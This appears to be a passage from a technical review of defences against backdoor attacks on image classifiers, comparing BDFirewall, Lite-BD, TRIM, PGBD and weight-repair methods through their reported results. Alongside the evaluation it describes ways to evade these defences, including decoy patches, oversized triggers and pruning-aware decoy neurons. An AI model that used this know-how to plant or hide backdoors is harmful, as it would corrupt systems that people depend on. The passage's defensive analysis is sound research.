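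Removing a stage leaves the classifier vulnerable to the triggers that stage targets. Without Stage I, BadNets succeeds 92.98% of the time, and without Stage III, WaNet succeeds 86.23% of the time.

Blended and SIG need both Stage II and Stage III. With Stage II alone, 26.14% of Blended attacks succeed, and with Stage III alone, 53.14% do. If the two stages stopped attacks independently, about 14% would get past both (0.26 × 0.53 ≈ 0.14), but only 4.03% do. The effect is clearer for SIG, where Stage III does almost nothing by itself but cuts the attack success rate from 14.94% to 2.71% after Stage II. Subtraction probably leaves stripes faint enough for light noise to break.

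Stage III mostly changes which wrong label the classifier gives to the pictures that Stage II fails to clean. For Blended, adding Stage III to Stage II lowers ASR by 22 points but raises PA by only 4. The other 18 points are pictures that lose the attacker's label but get another wrong one. The pictures that Stage II fails to clean are evidently too damaged for the classifier to recognise, even when the trigger no longer works.

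In the table, Stage II alone cuts WaNet's ASR from 89.71% to 59.73% and has a similar effect on BPP. Li and colleagues attribute this to the overlay network's output, which is never perfectly black and so slightly disturbs delicate triggers. But with Stage I also on, WaNet's ASR is 86.23%, which is hard to explain because Stage I has no effect on WaNet by itself. Something else may have differed between those runs.

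### What unneeded stages cost

A user who knew that the trigger was a patch could run only Stage I. For BadNets, PA would then be 90.67%, close to the 91.33% that the model scores on clean images with no defence. A user who didn't know the trigger type would need all three stages, which lower PA to 84.73%, about six points less than Stage I alone. The next table shows how PA falls for the three patch attacks in the ablation.

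| Attack | I only | I and II | I and III | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.67 | 87.04 | 86.67 | 84.73 |
| InputAware | 85.87 | 83.46 | 82.16 | 82.83 |
| TrojanNN | 87.78 | 87.56 | 84.68 | 84.72 |

Adding Stage III to Stage I causes a loss of three to four points in each case. The loss from adding Stage II varies more, from 3.6 points for BadNets to 0.2 for TrojanNN. Adding both stages causes a smaller loss than the sum of the two. For BPP and WaNet, which need only Stage III, the other two stages together cause a loss of less than a quarter of a point. Li and colleagues conclude that the stages do not interfere with one another, which is true of BPP and WaNet but not of the patches.

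The extra stages also raise BadNets' ASR, from 0.92% to 2.38%, but most of that 2.38% could be ordinary misclassification. With a PA of 84.73%, the classifier gets 15.27% of the pictures wrong. If those errors fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, 1.7% of the pictures would get the attacker's label by accident. The increase therefore doesn't show that the extra stages revive the trigger, and differences of about a percentage point in ASR are weak evidence of whether a trigger has survived.

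The ablation does not include clean accuracy, although most images users send will probably be clean. After a good repair, a patched image is close to a clean one, so the losses in the table are a rough guide to the losses on clean images.

BDFirewall could skip the later stages whenever its locator finds a patch, which might recover those points on patched images. Clean images would not benefit, because the locator finds no patch in them and the later stages would still have to run in case another kind of trigger is present. An attacker could also add a decoy patch to make BDFirewall skip the later stages.

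### The order experiment

Li and colleagues ran the three stages in all six orders on seven attacks. The table gives PA and then ASR for five of the attacks.

| Order | BadNets | TrojanNN | Blended | SIG | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, II, III | 84.73 / 2.38 | 84.72 / 2.25 | 74.69 / 4.01 | 74.71 / 1.95 | 84.44 / 2.77 |
| II, I, III | 83.21 / 0.65 | 81.84 / 1.56 | 74.08 / 4.00 | 75.33 / 0.33 | 82.85 / 1.48 |
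| I, III, II | 84.05 / 2.77 | 82.53 / 1.63 | 52.54 / 26.32 | 57.74 / 26.00 | 84.18 / 1.47 |
| II, III, I | 55.98 / 33.28 | 70.80 / 11.68 | 73.16 / 3.29 | 74.31 / 4.84 | 83.42 / 1.45 |
| III, I, II | 62.84 / 24.95 | 71.88 / 10.66 | 54.74 / 26.38 | 57.55 / 25.93 | 84.11 / 1.43 |
| III, II, I | 60.34 / 28.34 | 71.18 / 11.35 | 54.35 / 26.21 | 57.64 / 25.35 | 84.30 / 1.10 |

BDFirewall performs poorly against patch triggers in the three orders that put the noise stage before the patch stage, and against overlay triggers in the three that put it before the overlay stage. It performs well against WaNet in every order. Only two orders avoid both problems, and both end with the noise stage.

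Adding noise too early can be worse than not adding it at all. For SIG, Stages I and II without noise give a PA of 71.80% and an ASR of 14.94%. Putting the noise stage between them lowers PA to 57.74% and raises ASR to 26.00%. For Blended, the same change leaves ASR at 26% and lowers PA by almost 18 points. These results support Li and colleagues' argument for subtracting overlays before adding noise.

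The case for putting Stage I before Stage II is much weaker. Over the seven attacks, average PA is 81.3% with Stage I first and 79.7% with Stage II first. CIFAR-10 has about 9,000 test pictures outside the attacker's class, so a gap of 1.6 points is more than sampling error. But average ASR is lower with Stage II first, at 1.8% against 2.6%, and for BadNets it is 0.65% against 2.38%. A user who cares most about correct labels has a slight reason to run Stage I first, but the experiment does not show that this order is necessary.

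Each test picture also carried only one kind of trigger, so Li and colleagues did not test pictures with both a patch and an overlay. The order of the first two stages should matter most for those pictures, because each trigger could interfere with removing the other.

BDFirewall's summary of the experiment is misleading in places. It lists I, III, II among the orders that have only a minor effect. That is true for patches, which the sentence is about, but the same order raises ASR for Blended from 4.01% to 26.32%. The summary also says the harmless changes increase ASR by 0.59% "at worst", but the table shows an average decrease of 0.59 points.

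### Unfamiliar surrogate data and stronger triggers

Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with CIFAR-100 as the surrogate data instead of CIFAR-10. On average, CA fell by another 5.31 points and PA by 4.88, while ASR rose by 1.14. The largest increase in ASR was for SIG, from 1.95% to 8.41%. This makes sense because the overlay network has to learn what clean pictures look like to tell them apart from a trigger.

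The total loss of clean accuracy was then 9.6 points, leaving an average of 82.4%. SampDetox had 85.9%, but it used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is also an easy substitute for CIFAR-10, since both consist of equally small photographs of everyday objects and animals. The experiment doesn't show how well the defense would work on road signs or medical scans if the user could find only general photographs.

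BDFirewall also worked well when the triggers were changed to a larger BadNets grid, a patch of random pixels, a Firefox logo instead of TrojanNN's apple, and a different Hello Kitty image. PA stayed within two points of the original result for each trigger, and ASR never exceeded 5.35%.

BDFirewall did much worse against a SIG wave with a strength of 40 levels. PA was 59.12%, compared with 77.41% at a strength of 20. ASR was 7.67%, so a third of the pictures got a wrong label that the attacker had not chosen. Li and colleagues point out that SampDetox's PA against the strong wave was only 4.01%. But they leave this wave out of their averages for the new triggers and describe the overall change as minimal. With it included, average PA is 2.2 points lower on the new triggers than on the originals.

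The strong wave might satisfy an attacker who wants a stop sign mislabeled but doesn't care which wrong label it gets. It is easier for a person to see, but in an automated system there may be no one looking at the inputs.

### Running time

BDFirewall took 0.12 seconds to clean one picture, compared with 0.40 for SampDetox and 7.49 for ZIP. Li and colleagues report that it was 111 times as fast as ZIP and 294 times as fast as SampDetox on batches of 128 pictures.

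The last figure is so high largely because SampDetox handled batches slowly. It took 118.77 seconds to clean 64 pictures, or 1.86 seconds each, which is more than four times as long as it took to clean a picture on its own. A user could clean the same 64 pictures one at a time in about 26 seconds. BDFirewall took 0.65 seconds for the batch, so it would still be about 40 times as fast. BDFirewall needs 20 denoising steps and SampDetox needs up to 140, which suggests that BDFirewall would be about seven times as fast if both programs used the hardware equally well.

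Timings also differ between laboratories. Yu and colleagues found that ZIP was about twelve times as fast as SampDetox per Imagenette image, but Li and colleagues found that ZIP was nineteen times slower than SampDetox on single images.

Even BDFirewall makes a prediction take about 30 times as long as it would with the classifier alone. Li and colleagues tried to shorten this time with DDIM, the faster sampling method that ZIP uses. The table gives the time for 64 pictures, then PA and ASR.

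| Denoising steps | Seconds | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (standard) | 0.65 | 84.73 / 2.38 | 74.69 / 4.01 | 84.44 / 2.77 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 81.78 / 0.53 | 61.83 / 8.12 | 76.15 / 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 44.15 / 0.25 | 19.08 / 18.05 | 46.97 / 0.21 |
| None | 0.02 | 29.93 / 0.17 | 17.28 / 28.97 | 45.94 / 0.10 |

Using five denoising steps cuts the time by more than half, but it lowers PA by 13 points for Blended, compared with only three for BadNets. With no denoising, BadNets and WaNet have their lowest ASRs in the table, but the classifier gets more than half of the pictures wrong. The attack fails in this case because the defender's noise has made the pictures unreadable.

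### Green cars, sunglasses and a defence that changes the model

Li and colleagues expected BDFirewall to fail against three attacks with natural-looking triggers, but it failed against only one, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, which uses green cars as the trigger. The other two are PhysicalBA, which uses a patch, and Refool, which adds a reflection like one in a photograph taken through a window. Both of these triggers are foreign to the scene, and BDFirewall removed them.

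Li and colleagues consider this a small gap in practice because the attacker can use only pictures from one subclass, rather than adding the trigger to any image. That fairly describes green cars, but other semantic triggers are less restricted, such as sunglasses, which anyone can put on in front of a camera.

A purifier that is allowed to query the model can counter some semantic triggers. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) repaint one region at a time and check whether the prediction changes. This cut ASR from 91.61% to 5.13% against a semantic trigger called VSSC. But their method skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because these probably show the main subject. It would therefore skip a green car in close-up.

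The alternative is to change the model. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues present their 2025 repair method, PGBD, as the first successful defence against semantic triggers. PGBD retrains the model so that images of other classes stop drifting towards the attacker's class, and it doesn't look for the trigger in the image.

PGBD works on the activations $h(x)$, the numbers that a late layer of the network produces for an image $x$. For every class $c$, it averages the activations of clean images to get a typical point, the prototype $P_c$. If $t$ is the attacker's class, then

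$$V_c = P_t - P_c$$

is the direction from class $c$ towards it. Amula and colleagues found that triggered images move in roughly this direction, so a defender can estimate the backdoor's effect from clean images alone. PGBD then takes the squared distance of an image from its own prototype, $L_p = \lVert h(x) - P_c\rVert^2$. The gradient of this distance, $\nabla L_p$, points from the prototype to the image. The loss for retraining is

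$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{\nabla L_p \cdot V_c}{\lVert \nabla L_p\rVert\,\lVert V_c\rVert},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ is 10. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 for an image that lies straight towards the attacker's class from its own prototype, 0 for one that lies off to the side, and −1 for one that lies directly away. Retraining therefore penalises features that pull images towards the attacker's class, whatever the trigger looks like.

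The tests used photographs of ten celebrities for each trigger. The sunglasses were real, while the tattoos and masks came from Snapchat filters. The table gives CA and then ASR, and includes for comparison FT-SAM, another method that retrains the model on clean data.

| Trigger | Before repair | PGBD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 93.33 / 86.19 | 71.67 / 4.97 | 89.35 / 25.97 |
| Tattoo | 78.40 / 72.10 | 86.53 / 2.40 | 92.30 / 9.23 |
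| Mask | 69.23 / 99.69 | 63.46 / 3.33 | 75.90 / 48.19 |

PGBD stops nearly all the attacks, but against the sunglasses trigger it lowers clean accuracy by more than 21 points, five times BDFirewall's average loss on CIFAR-10. Amula and colleagues don't report PA, so it is unclear how often the repaired model recognises a person wearing the sunglasses.

PGBD requires the weights and clean images that most repair methods need, plus the attacker's target class, which existing tools can usually infer from the model. A variant that treats each class as the target in turn doesn't need this information. For the sunglasses trigger, the variant cut the attack success rate further, to 1.67%, but clean accuracy fell to 63.33%.

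Sunglasses, tattoos and masks are all additions to a face, so none of these triggers is quite like the green car. PGBD might still work on a car's own colour, because it doesn't have to separate the trigger from the rest of the picture. However, the main experiments include no trigger of that kind.

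## Lite-BD and TRIM, which query the model to check that the trigger is gone

BDFirewall never queries the model, so it cannot tell when a trigger is gone and runs every stage on every image. Lite-BD and TRIM, two defences from 2026, use the model's labels to check. Lite-BD alters the whole image and tries a second treatment only if the label stays the same. TRIM repaints one region at a time and cleans only the regions that affect the label. Both work with black-box access and need no clean images.

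The two methods rely on the same test. Let $x$ be the suspicious image and $x'$ an altered copy. If

$$f(x') \neq f(x),$$

they conclude that the alteration removed a trigger. A working trigger holds the label at the attacker's choice, so breaking it should change the label. An ordinary image should keep its label if the alteration is mild.

### Ten ways to disturb a trigger

In *Lite-BD*, published in February 2026, Miah and Bi first compared ten simple transformations and tried to undo most of them afterwards. They tested the transformations on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures against five attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SIG and BPP). The table gives the average fall in ASR and CA, in percentage points.

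| Transformation | Fall in ASR | Fall in CA |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and enlarge | 83.6 | 38.4 |
| Blur and sharpen | 82.4 | 32.0 |
| Change of perspective | 68.8 | 9.2 |
| Crop and restore size | 68.4 | 14.4 |
| Elastic deformation | 67.0 | 5.4 |
| JPEG compression | 48.4 | 13.6 |
| Median filter | 32.2 | 31.0 |
| Add noise and denoise | 27.2 | 17.6 |
| Colour changes | −0.2 | 16.2 |
| Rotate and rotate back | −0.2 | 27.4 |

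Miah and Bi chose shrinking because it stopped the most attacks, but it stopped only six more than blurring did, out of 500 triggered pictures. It also did the most damage to clean pictures. Elastic deformation stopped four fifths as many attacks and did a seventh of the damage. The comparison doesn't include PA, so a transformation could score well by making pictures unreadable. Miah and Bi also tested each transformation at only one strength, such as a rotation of 15 degrees, and other strengths might have changed the ranking.

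### How Lite-BD works

The first stage shrinks an image of $H \times W$ pixels to $\lfloor sH \rfloor \times \lfloor sW \rfloor$, where $s$ is a random factor below 1. A super-resolution network then enlarges the image to its original size, adding plausible detail. Miah and Bi tried two networks, Real-ESRGAN and SwinIR, without training them further.

Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. At half size, a two-by-two checkerboard with the values 0, 255, 255 and 0 becomes one grey pixel of about 128, which holds no trace of the checkerboard for the enlarging network to restore. Broad patterns survive much better. If a wave like SIG's repeats six times across a 32-pixel picture, averaging neighbouring columns preserves $\cos(6\pi/32)$, or 83%, of its strength.

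The second stage is for such patterns. A Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}$, describes an image as a sum of waves, with the broadest waves at the centre of a grid and the finest at its corners. Lite-BD measures how far each point $p$ on the grid lies from the centre $c$, as a share of the distance from the centre to a corner. With positions counted from one corner, this share is

$$d(p) = \frac{\lVert p - c\rVert}{\lVert c\rVert}.$$

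It divides this distance into $n$ equal bands, which form rings around the centre. A mask $M_i$ is 0 inside band $i$ and 1 elsewhere, so the image without that band is

$$\tilde x_i = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M_i \odot \mathcal{F}(x')\big).$$

The complete procedure for an input $x$ is:

1. Query the model for $f(x)$.
2. Shrink $x$ by a random factor and enlarge it again, which gives $x'$.
3. If $f(x') \neq f(x)$, return $x'$ and stop.
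4. Otherwise, remove each band of $x'$ in turn and query the model with each result.
5. If any of these labels differ from $f(x)$, take the picture that lost the highest of those bands, sharpen its edges and return it.
6. If no label differs, return the original $x$.

Step 5 gives priority to the highest band because people and classifiers can usually recognise a picture without its finest detail. The stripes in the example above lie about a quarter of the way from the centre to a corner, where the waves also make up much of the picture's real content, so removing the stripes also removes some of the object.

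### Lite-BD's results

Miah and Bi tested ten attacks on a ResNet-18 using CIFAR-10. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the version with Real-ESRGAN. CL is the label-consistent attack that earlier tables call LC. Poison-Ink and LIRA are further attacks with nearly invisible triggers.

| Attack | CA, no defence | CA | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 2.4 |
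| Blended | 94.6 | 88.5 | 83.8 | 2.3 |
| WaNet | 94.5 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 5.2 |
| SIG | 86.6 | 88.8 | 42.8 | 35.6 |
| CL | 86.5 | 88.9 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| BPP | 94.5 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 1.3 |
| TrojanNN | 94.7 | 88.1 | 80.6 | 7.2 |
| LF | 94.4 | 88.4 | 89.3 | 1.6 |
| Poison-Ink | 94.6 | 87.3 | 77.9 | 14.8 |
| LIRA | 94.1 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 1.4 |
| Average | 93.3 | 88.2 | 82.1 | 7.2 |

For several attacks, PA is higher than CA, so the classifier is more accurate on triggered pictures than on clean ones. This happens because most BadNets pictures leave after the first stage and have to be classified correctly only once, while a clean picture has to keep its label through the first stage and the removal of every band. If a clean picture's correct label changes at any of these steps, Lite-BD returns the altered picture, usually with the wrong label.

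The effect is much stronger on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. For the BPP attack, CA fell from 94.9% to 54.7%, while PA was 79.5%. Over all ten attacks, CA fell from 93.7% to 73.4%. But a changed label can also correct a mistake, which may be why CA rose slightly for SIG and CL on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the defense did worst against SIG. More than a third of the triggered pictures kept the attacker's label, and another 21.6% got some other wrong label. With SwinIR, SIG's ASR was 1.1%, but PA was only 51.6%. SwinIR did worse against LIRA, with an ASR of 22.4%. On GTSRB's traffic signs, BadNets still had an ASR of 54.4% against the Real-ESRGAN version.

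Miah and Bi also ran each stage separately on 1,000 pictures per attack. The table gives PA and then ASR for three of the attacks.

| Attack | Rescaling only | Band removal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.9 / 4.0 | 4.0 / 98.2 | 92.1 / 1.7 |
| SIG | 4.4 / 95.3 | 63.2 / 3.2 | 48.4 / 22.6 |
| LF | 7.5 / 94.4 | 68.9 / 21.1 | 74.8 / 11.1 |

Rescaling provides nearly all of the defense against BadNets but does almost nothing against the two broad patterns. For SIG, the full method is clearly worse than band removal alone. This may be because the enlarging network sharpens the stripes, which would spread them over several bands, while Lite-BD removes only one band at a time. Lite-BD could avoid this by filtering the original image instead of the rescaled one.

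The figures for both stages also differ from the main results by more than sampling error. SIG's ASR is 22.6% here but 35.6% in the main results, and LF's is 11.1% here but 1.6% there. The random shrinking factor may explain some of the difference, but an average over ten attacks does not show how much the result for a single attack can vary.

### How TRIM finds the region to clean

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used TRIM (Trigger Removal by Identifying Manipulated Regions) against the semantic trigger VSSC. Whereas Lite-BD alters the whole image, TRIM looks for the part that controls the label. It first runs the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines the objects and parts in any picture, to get a mask $M_i$ for each region.

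TRIM skips any region larger than a quarter of the image. For each of the others, it makes a copy $x_i$ of the picture with only that region repainted. Large pictures go to Stable Diffusion, which invents something that suits the surroundings. For small ones, a much quicker method fills the hole with a weighted average of nearby pixels. TRIM then queries the model with each copy and joins the masks of the regions that changed the label:

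$$M = \bigcup_{i:\, f(x_i)\neq f(x)} M_i.$$

Finally, it goes back to the original picture, repaints everything in $M$ at once and takes the model's label for the result.

In one example, a picture of a cassette player contains a yellow square that makes the model answer "tench", a kind of fish. Repainting the yellow square changes the label to "cassette player", while repainting the player's door, a computer mouse, a sheet of paper or the base of a monitor does not change it. In a second example, a stop sign has a patch that makes the model answer "turn left". Repainting any letter of the word "stop" has no effect, but repainting the patch restores the right label.

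Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy take these examples as evidence that TRIM does not overreact to harmless regions. The evidence is weak, because the trigger was still in place whenever TRIM repainted a letter, and a strong trigger keeps the label the same whatever happens to the rest of the sign. Repainting the same letters on a clean stop sign might change the label.

### TRIM's results, its size limit and its memory

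Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM cut average ASR from 97.94% to 3.77% and lowered CA from 91.89% to 85.83%. On ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, ASR fell from 78.45% to 5.06% and CA from 81.58% to 76.81%. The starting ASR on ImageNet-10 is low because one of the five attacks succeeded only 10.46% of the time without a defence. These comparisons don't include PA, so they don't show how often the model gave the correct label when an attack was stopped.

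The triggers in the main comparison were 3 by 3 pixels, apparently including Blended, which would make it a faint patch here instead of a pattern over the whole image. TRIM's ASR of 6.13% for Blended on CIFAR-10 is therefore no evidence that it can remove a full-size Hello Kitty trigger. The tests did not include WaNet or BPP.

The most difficult attack was an input-aware one, in which every picture has its own trigger. TRIM reduced its ASR from 98.12% to 16.34%, the highest remaining ASR in any of the CIFAR-10 tests. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that such triggers are harder to isolate as regions and rarely resemble triggers TRIM has already encountered.

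#### The size limit

The size limit keeps TRIM from repainting the object the model is supposed to recognise. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy appear to have varied this limit on part of ImageNet-10, using a patch 24 pixels wide. Without a defence, CA was 79.11% and ASR was 90.7%.

| Largest region allowed, as a share of the image | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 78.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.35 | 62.0 | 9.3 |
| 0.50 | 38.2 | 12.1 |
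| 0.75 | 37.4 | 12.4 |

With a loose limit, TRIM can paint out the fish in a clean picture of a fish and wrongly flag it as a trigger because the label changes. A very strict limit let more attacks succeed in a separate test on ImageNet-10, where ASR was 10.5% with a limit of 0.1 and about 3% with limits of 0.2 and 0.3. These results led to the default of 0.25. With that default, a trigger covering more than a quarter of the picture can get past the defence.

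#### The memory of earlier regions

To save time, TRIM remembers the regions it has tested. A second network turns each region into a list of numbers, $z_i$, and TRIM compares it with the stored list $z_j$ of every earlier region:

$$\kappa(z_i, z_j) = \exp\big(-\gamma\,\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2\big).$$

The result is 1 for identical regions and falls towards 0 as they become less alike; $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. If the result exceeds 0.9, TRIM reuses the earlier verdict, harmless or suspicious, without a new test. After 1,000 pictures, only 10.23% of the regions on CIFAR-10 and 27.66% on ImageNet-10 still needed repainting.

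Reusing a verdict can also repeat a mistake. If TRIM wrongly identifies a patch of grass as a trigger, it will repaint similar grass in later pictures. In a test with the size limit at 0.35, CA was 73.1% when TRIM required a similarity of 0.95, 62.0% at 0.90 and 24.9% at 0.80. The default is thus in a range where a small change in the required similarity makes a large difference to CA.

#### Running time

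On an RTX 4090, the standard version of SAM took 0.53 seconds to outline the regions of a large picture, and Stable Diffusion took 5.87 seconds per repainting. An ImageNet-10 picture has about 50 regions, so testing them all with Stable Diffusion would take around five minutes, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a total of about seven seconds per picture. That total would make sense if TRIM used the quick method, which takes 0.02 seconds, for the trial repaintings and Stable Diffusion only once at the end. Using a lighter version of SAM and the quick method throughout would make the whole process much faster.

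### What a changed label can mean

Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019) had already pointed out in *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* that a label can change for two reasons. Their method, NEO, covers part of the picture with a square in the picture's most common colour. The square may hide either a trigger or something needed to classify the picture.

Suppose a clean sign shows a speed limit of 30, and SAM outlines the 3 as a separate region. Repainting the 3 could change the label to another speed limit. TRIM would then flag the 3, paint it out and return the wrong limit. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results on GTSRB are consistent with this concern, as TRIM lowered CA from 96.98% to 87.78% for one of the three backdoored models.

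False alarms also add up over many tests. If each test independently changed the label of 0.5% of clean pictures, at least one of eleven tests would change the label for $1 - 0.995^{11}$, or 5.4%, of them. Narrower bands in Lite-BD or smaller regions in TRIM make each alteration milder but require more tests.

The opposite error occurs when the alteration leaves the trigger working. For example, the model labels a picture of a frog with SIG's stripes "truck". Rescaling leaves most of the stripes in place, and if they also survive the removal of each single band, the model still answers "truck" every time. Lite-BD then treats the picture as clean and returns the original, with the stripes at full strength.

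STRIP, an older detector, lays other pictures over the input and treats a constant label as a sign of a backdoor (*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, 2020), which is the opposite of Lite-BD's conclusion. The two readings are compatible because the methods alter the input differently. STRIP's overlays are meant to spoil the content and leave the trigger working, so only a trigger could keep the label constant. Lite-BD's alterations are meant to break the trigger and preserve the content. When they fail to break a trigger, it keeps the label constant, which is the effect STRIP is designed to detect.

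#### Pasting the region into clean pictures

Udeshi and colleagues added a second test to separate the two causes of a changed label. NEO cuts out the pixels under its square and pastes them into clean pictures of the class the model chose with the square in place. If more than a set share of these pictures change label (80% in the traffic-sign test), the pixels probably contain a trigger. Pasting a digit 3 onto other signs should rarely change that many labels.

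They tried this on 500 pictures of US traffic signs, 50 of which had a trigger:

| | Triggered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Covering only | 40 of 50 | 15 of 450 |
| With the pasting test | 38 of 50 | 8 of 450 |

The second test removed almost half of the false alarms but missed two more triggers. In practice, triggers are probably much rarer than one picture in ten. At the same rates, a stream of 10,000 pictures with ten triggers would produce about eight correct alarms and 177 false ones. If a defence changed the label after each alarm, most of its changes would be mistakes.

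*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) uses a stricter version of the pasting test. It checks whether all the clean pictures get the same label after pasting, which is unlikely unless the region contains a trigger.

TRIM and Lite-BD can't run either version because they have no clean pictures. Pasting also fails against input-aware triggers, because *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* trains the model so that a trigger made for one picture doesn't work on another. TRIM's removal test doesn't depend on a trigger working on other pictures, which may be why TRIM still stopped most of the input-aware attacks.

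### Two triggers that hide each other

Suppose a stop sign has two patches, and either one is enough to make the model classify the sign as "speed limit". When TRIM repaints either patch alone, the other keeps the label at "speed limit", so TRIM flags nothing. Repainting both together would restore "stop". This problem doesn't arise if the backdoor needs both patches, because repainting either one then disables it.

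This may explain TRIM's good results against attacks with several parts. TRIM cut the ASR of a distributed trigger, whose scattered pieces work together, from 88.21% to 2.03%, and that of two separate triggers in one picture from 91.56% to 3.45%. If each of the two separate triggers had been enough alone, TRIM should have failed nearly every time. More likely, only one of them controlled the label or the model needed both.

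Two triggers with different targets cause another error. If trigger A targets a limit of 50, trigger B targets a limit of 80, and B is stronger, the model answers "80". Repainting B changes the label to "50", so TRIM flags B, repaints only B and returns "50", even though a changed label is not necessarily the true one. Lite-BD could make the same mistake if it stops after rescaling has broken only the stronger trigger.

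Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that a dominant trigger can hide a weaker one. They expect TRIM's memory to help, because TRIM will recognise the dominant trigger in later pictures and can focus on the other regions. But under their rule, TRIM records any region that did not change the label as harmless, so it would record the weaker trigger that way and skip it the next time.

A better remedy would be to repeat the whole search on the cleaned picture, ignoring the memory. That would expose a weaker trigger with a different target, but it would take more queries. It would not help with A and B on the stop sign, where the first search finds nothing. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method section, TRIM cleans all flagged regions together, but an appendix limits it to the first trigger it detects, to save time.

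BDMAE avoids the problem of the two equal patches because it hides many tiles at once. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) chose this approach in *Mask and Restore* partly because a model may still give the attacker's label when part of a complex trigger remains. If each patch fits in one tile of BDMAE's 14 by 14 grid, a random mask that hides three quarters of the tiles covers both patches 56% of the time, and the label can then change.

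BDMAE then scores each tile by how often it was hidden when the label changed. If only the two patches affect the label, their tiles score 0.56, while any other tile scores about 0.42. With a single patch, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.56. Two patches therefore leave a smaller gap, whereas TRIM's one-by-one test leaves none, since it gives both patches the same result as harmless regions.

### Fixed stages and stages on demand

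The defences use different rules to set how much treatment an image gets. Yang and colleagues adjust the noise to the visibility of the trigger, and Li and colleagues send every image through three stages, from the most to the least visible trigger. Lite-BD rescales first because rescaling takes only one extra query and breaks many kinds of trigger, including BadNets' visible patch and WaNet's nearly invisible warp, so its order depends little on visibility. It runs band removal only when rescaling has not changed the label.

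Stopping early avoids damaging a triggered picture with treatments it does not need. In BDFirewall, the two unneeded stages lowered PA for BadNets by about six points. Stopping early also saves time, but not on clean pictures. They normally keep their label, so Lite-BD runs every test on them before returning them unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the Real-ESRGAN version took 0.02 seconds for a BadNets picture and 0.12 seconds for an LF picture, which usually needs both stages. A clean picture should take about as long as the LF picture.

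Lite-BD queries the model twice for a trigger that rescaling breaks and $n+2$ times for a clean picture that passes every test. TRIM needs about 50 queries for its first pictures from ImageNet-10, and fewer as its memory fills. BDFirewall sends the model one cleaned picture and accepts its prediction. Li and colleagues ruled out test queries because a customer who pays for each prediction would have to pay for those too.

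## Repairing the weights of an image classifier

A user who has the model file can try to repair the model once instead of cleaning every input. Many repairs have several steps too, but the steps are based on the structure of the network or its training, not on the classes of trigger. The trigger's visibility still affects the results, partly because some repairs rely on the trigger being small.

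### Pruning before fine-tuning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from the observation that a trigger often activates neurons that are nearly silent on clean inputs. Their repair has four steps:

1. Run clean inputs through the model and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.
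3. Stop when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune what is left, which means training it briefly on clean data.

Fine-tuning alone can miss the silent neurons. Let $a_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$, and $w_{kj}$ the weight that connects it to neuron $k$ in the next layer. Training changes this weight in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{kj}} = \delta_k\, a_j,$$

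where $\delta_k$ is the effect of neuron $k$'s input on the error. If neuron $j$ is silent on every clean input, $a_j$ is always zero and the weight stays as the attacker set it.

Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it. The attacker first trains a clean model, prunes its inactive neurons, and trains the backdoor into the remaining ones. The attacker then restores the pruned neurons as decoys, which the defender will remove first. On a face-recognition model built this way, accuracy on clean inputs fell below 23% before pruning disabled the backdoor. Fine-tuning works better against this attack because the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, so training on clean inputs changes their weights.

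The table shows the attack success rates that Liu and colleagues measured, in per cent.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | With decoys | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Spoken digits | With decoys | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
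| Traffic signs | With decoys | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. The traffic-sign figures are high partly because that attacker wanted any wrong label, so every mistake the trigger causes counts as a successful attack.

### Reconstructing the trigger and unlearning it

A defender who knew the trigger could easily repair the model by adding the trigger to clean images, keeping the true labels, and retraining until the model ignored it. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, tries to recover the trigger from the model.

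They treat each class in turn as the attacker's possible target and search for the smallest patch that moves images of all other classes into it. The patch has the same form as a BadNets trigger. In a clean model, such a patch has to be fairly large for every class. A backdoor provides a shortcut to one class. If $d_i$ is the size of the smallest patch that works for class $i$, and $t$ is the attacker's class, then

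$$d_t \le |\Delta| \ll \min_{i \ne t} d_i,$$

where $|\Delta|$ is the size of the real trigger. For example, if nine classes need patches of 80 to 120 pixels and the tenth needs only 8, the tenth is probably the target. Neural Cleanse looks for such an outlier, and its patch then serves as the reconstructed trigger.

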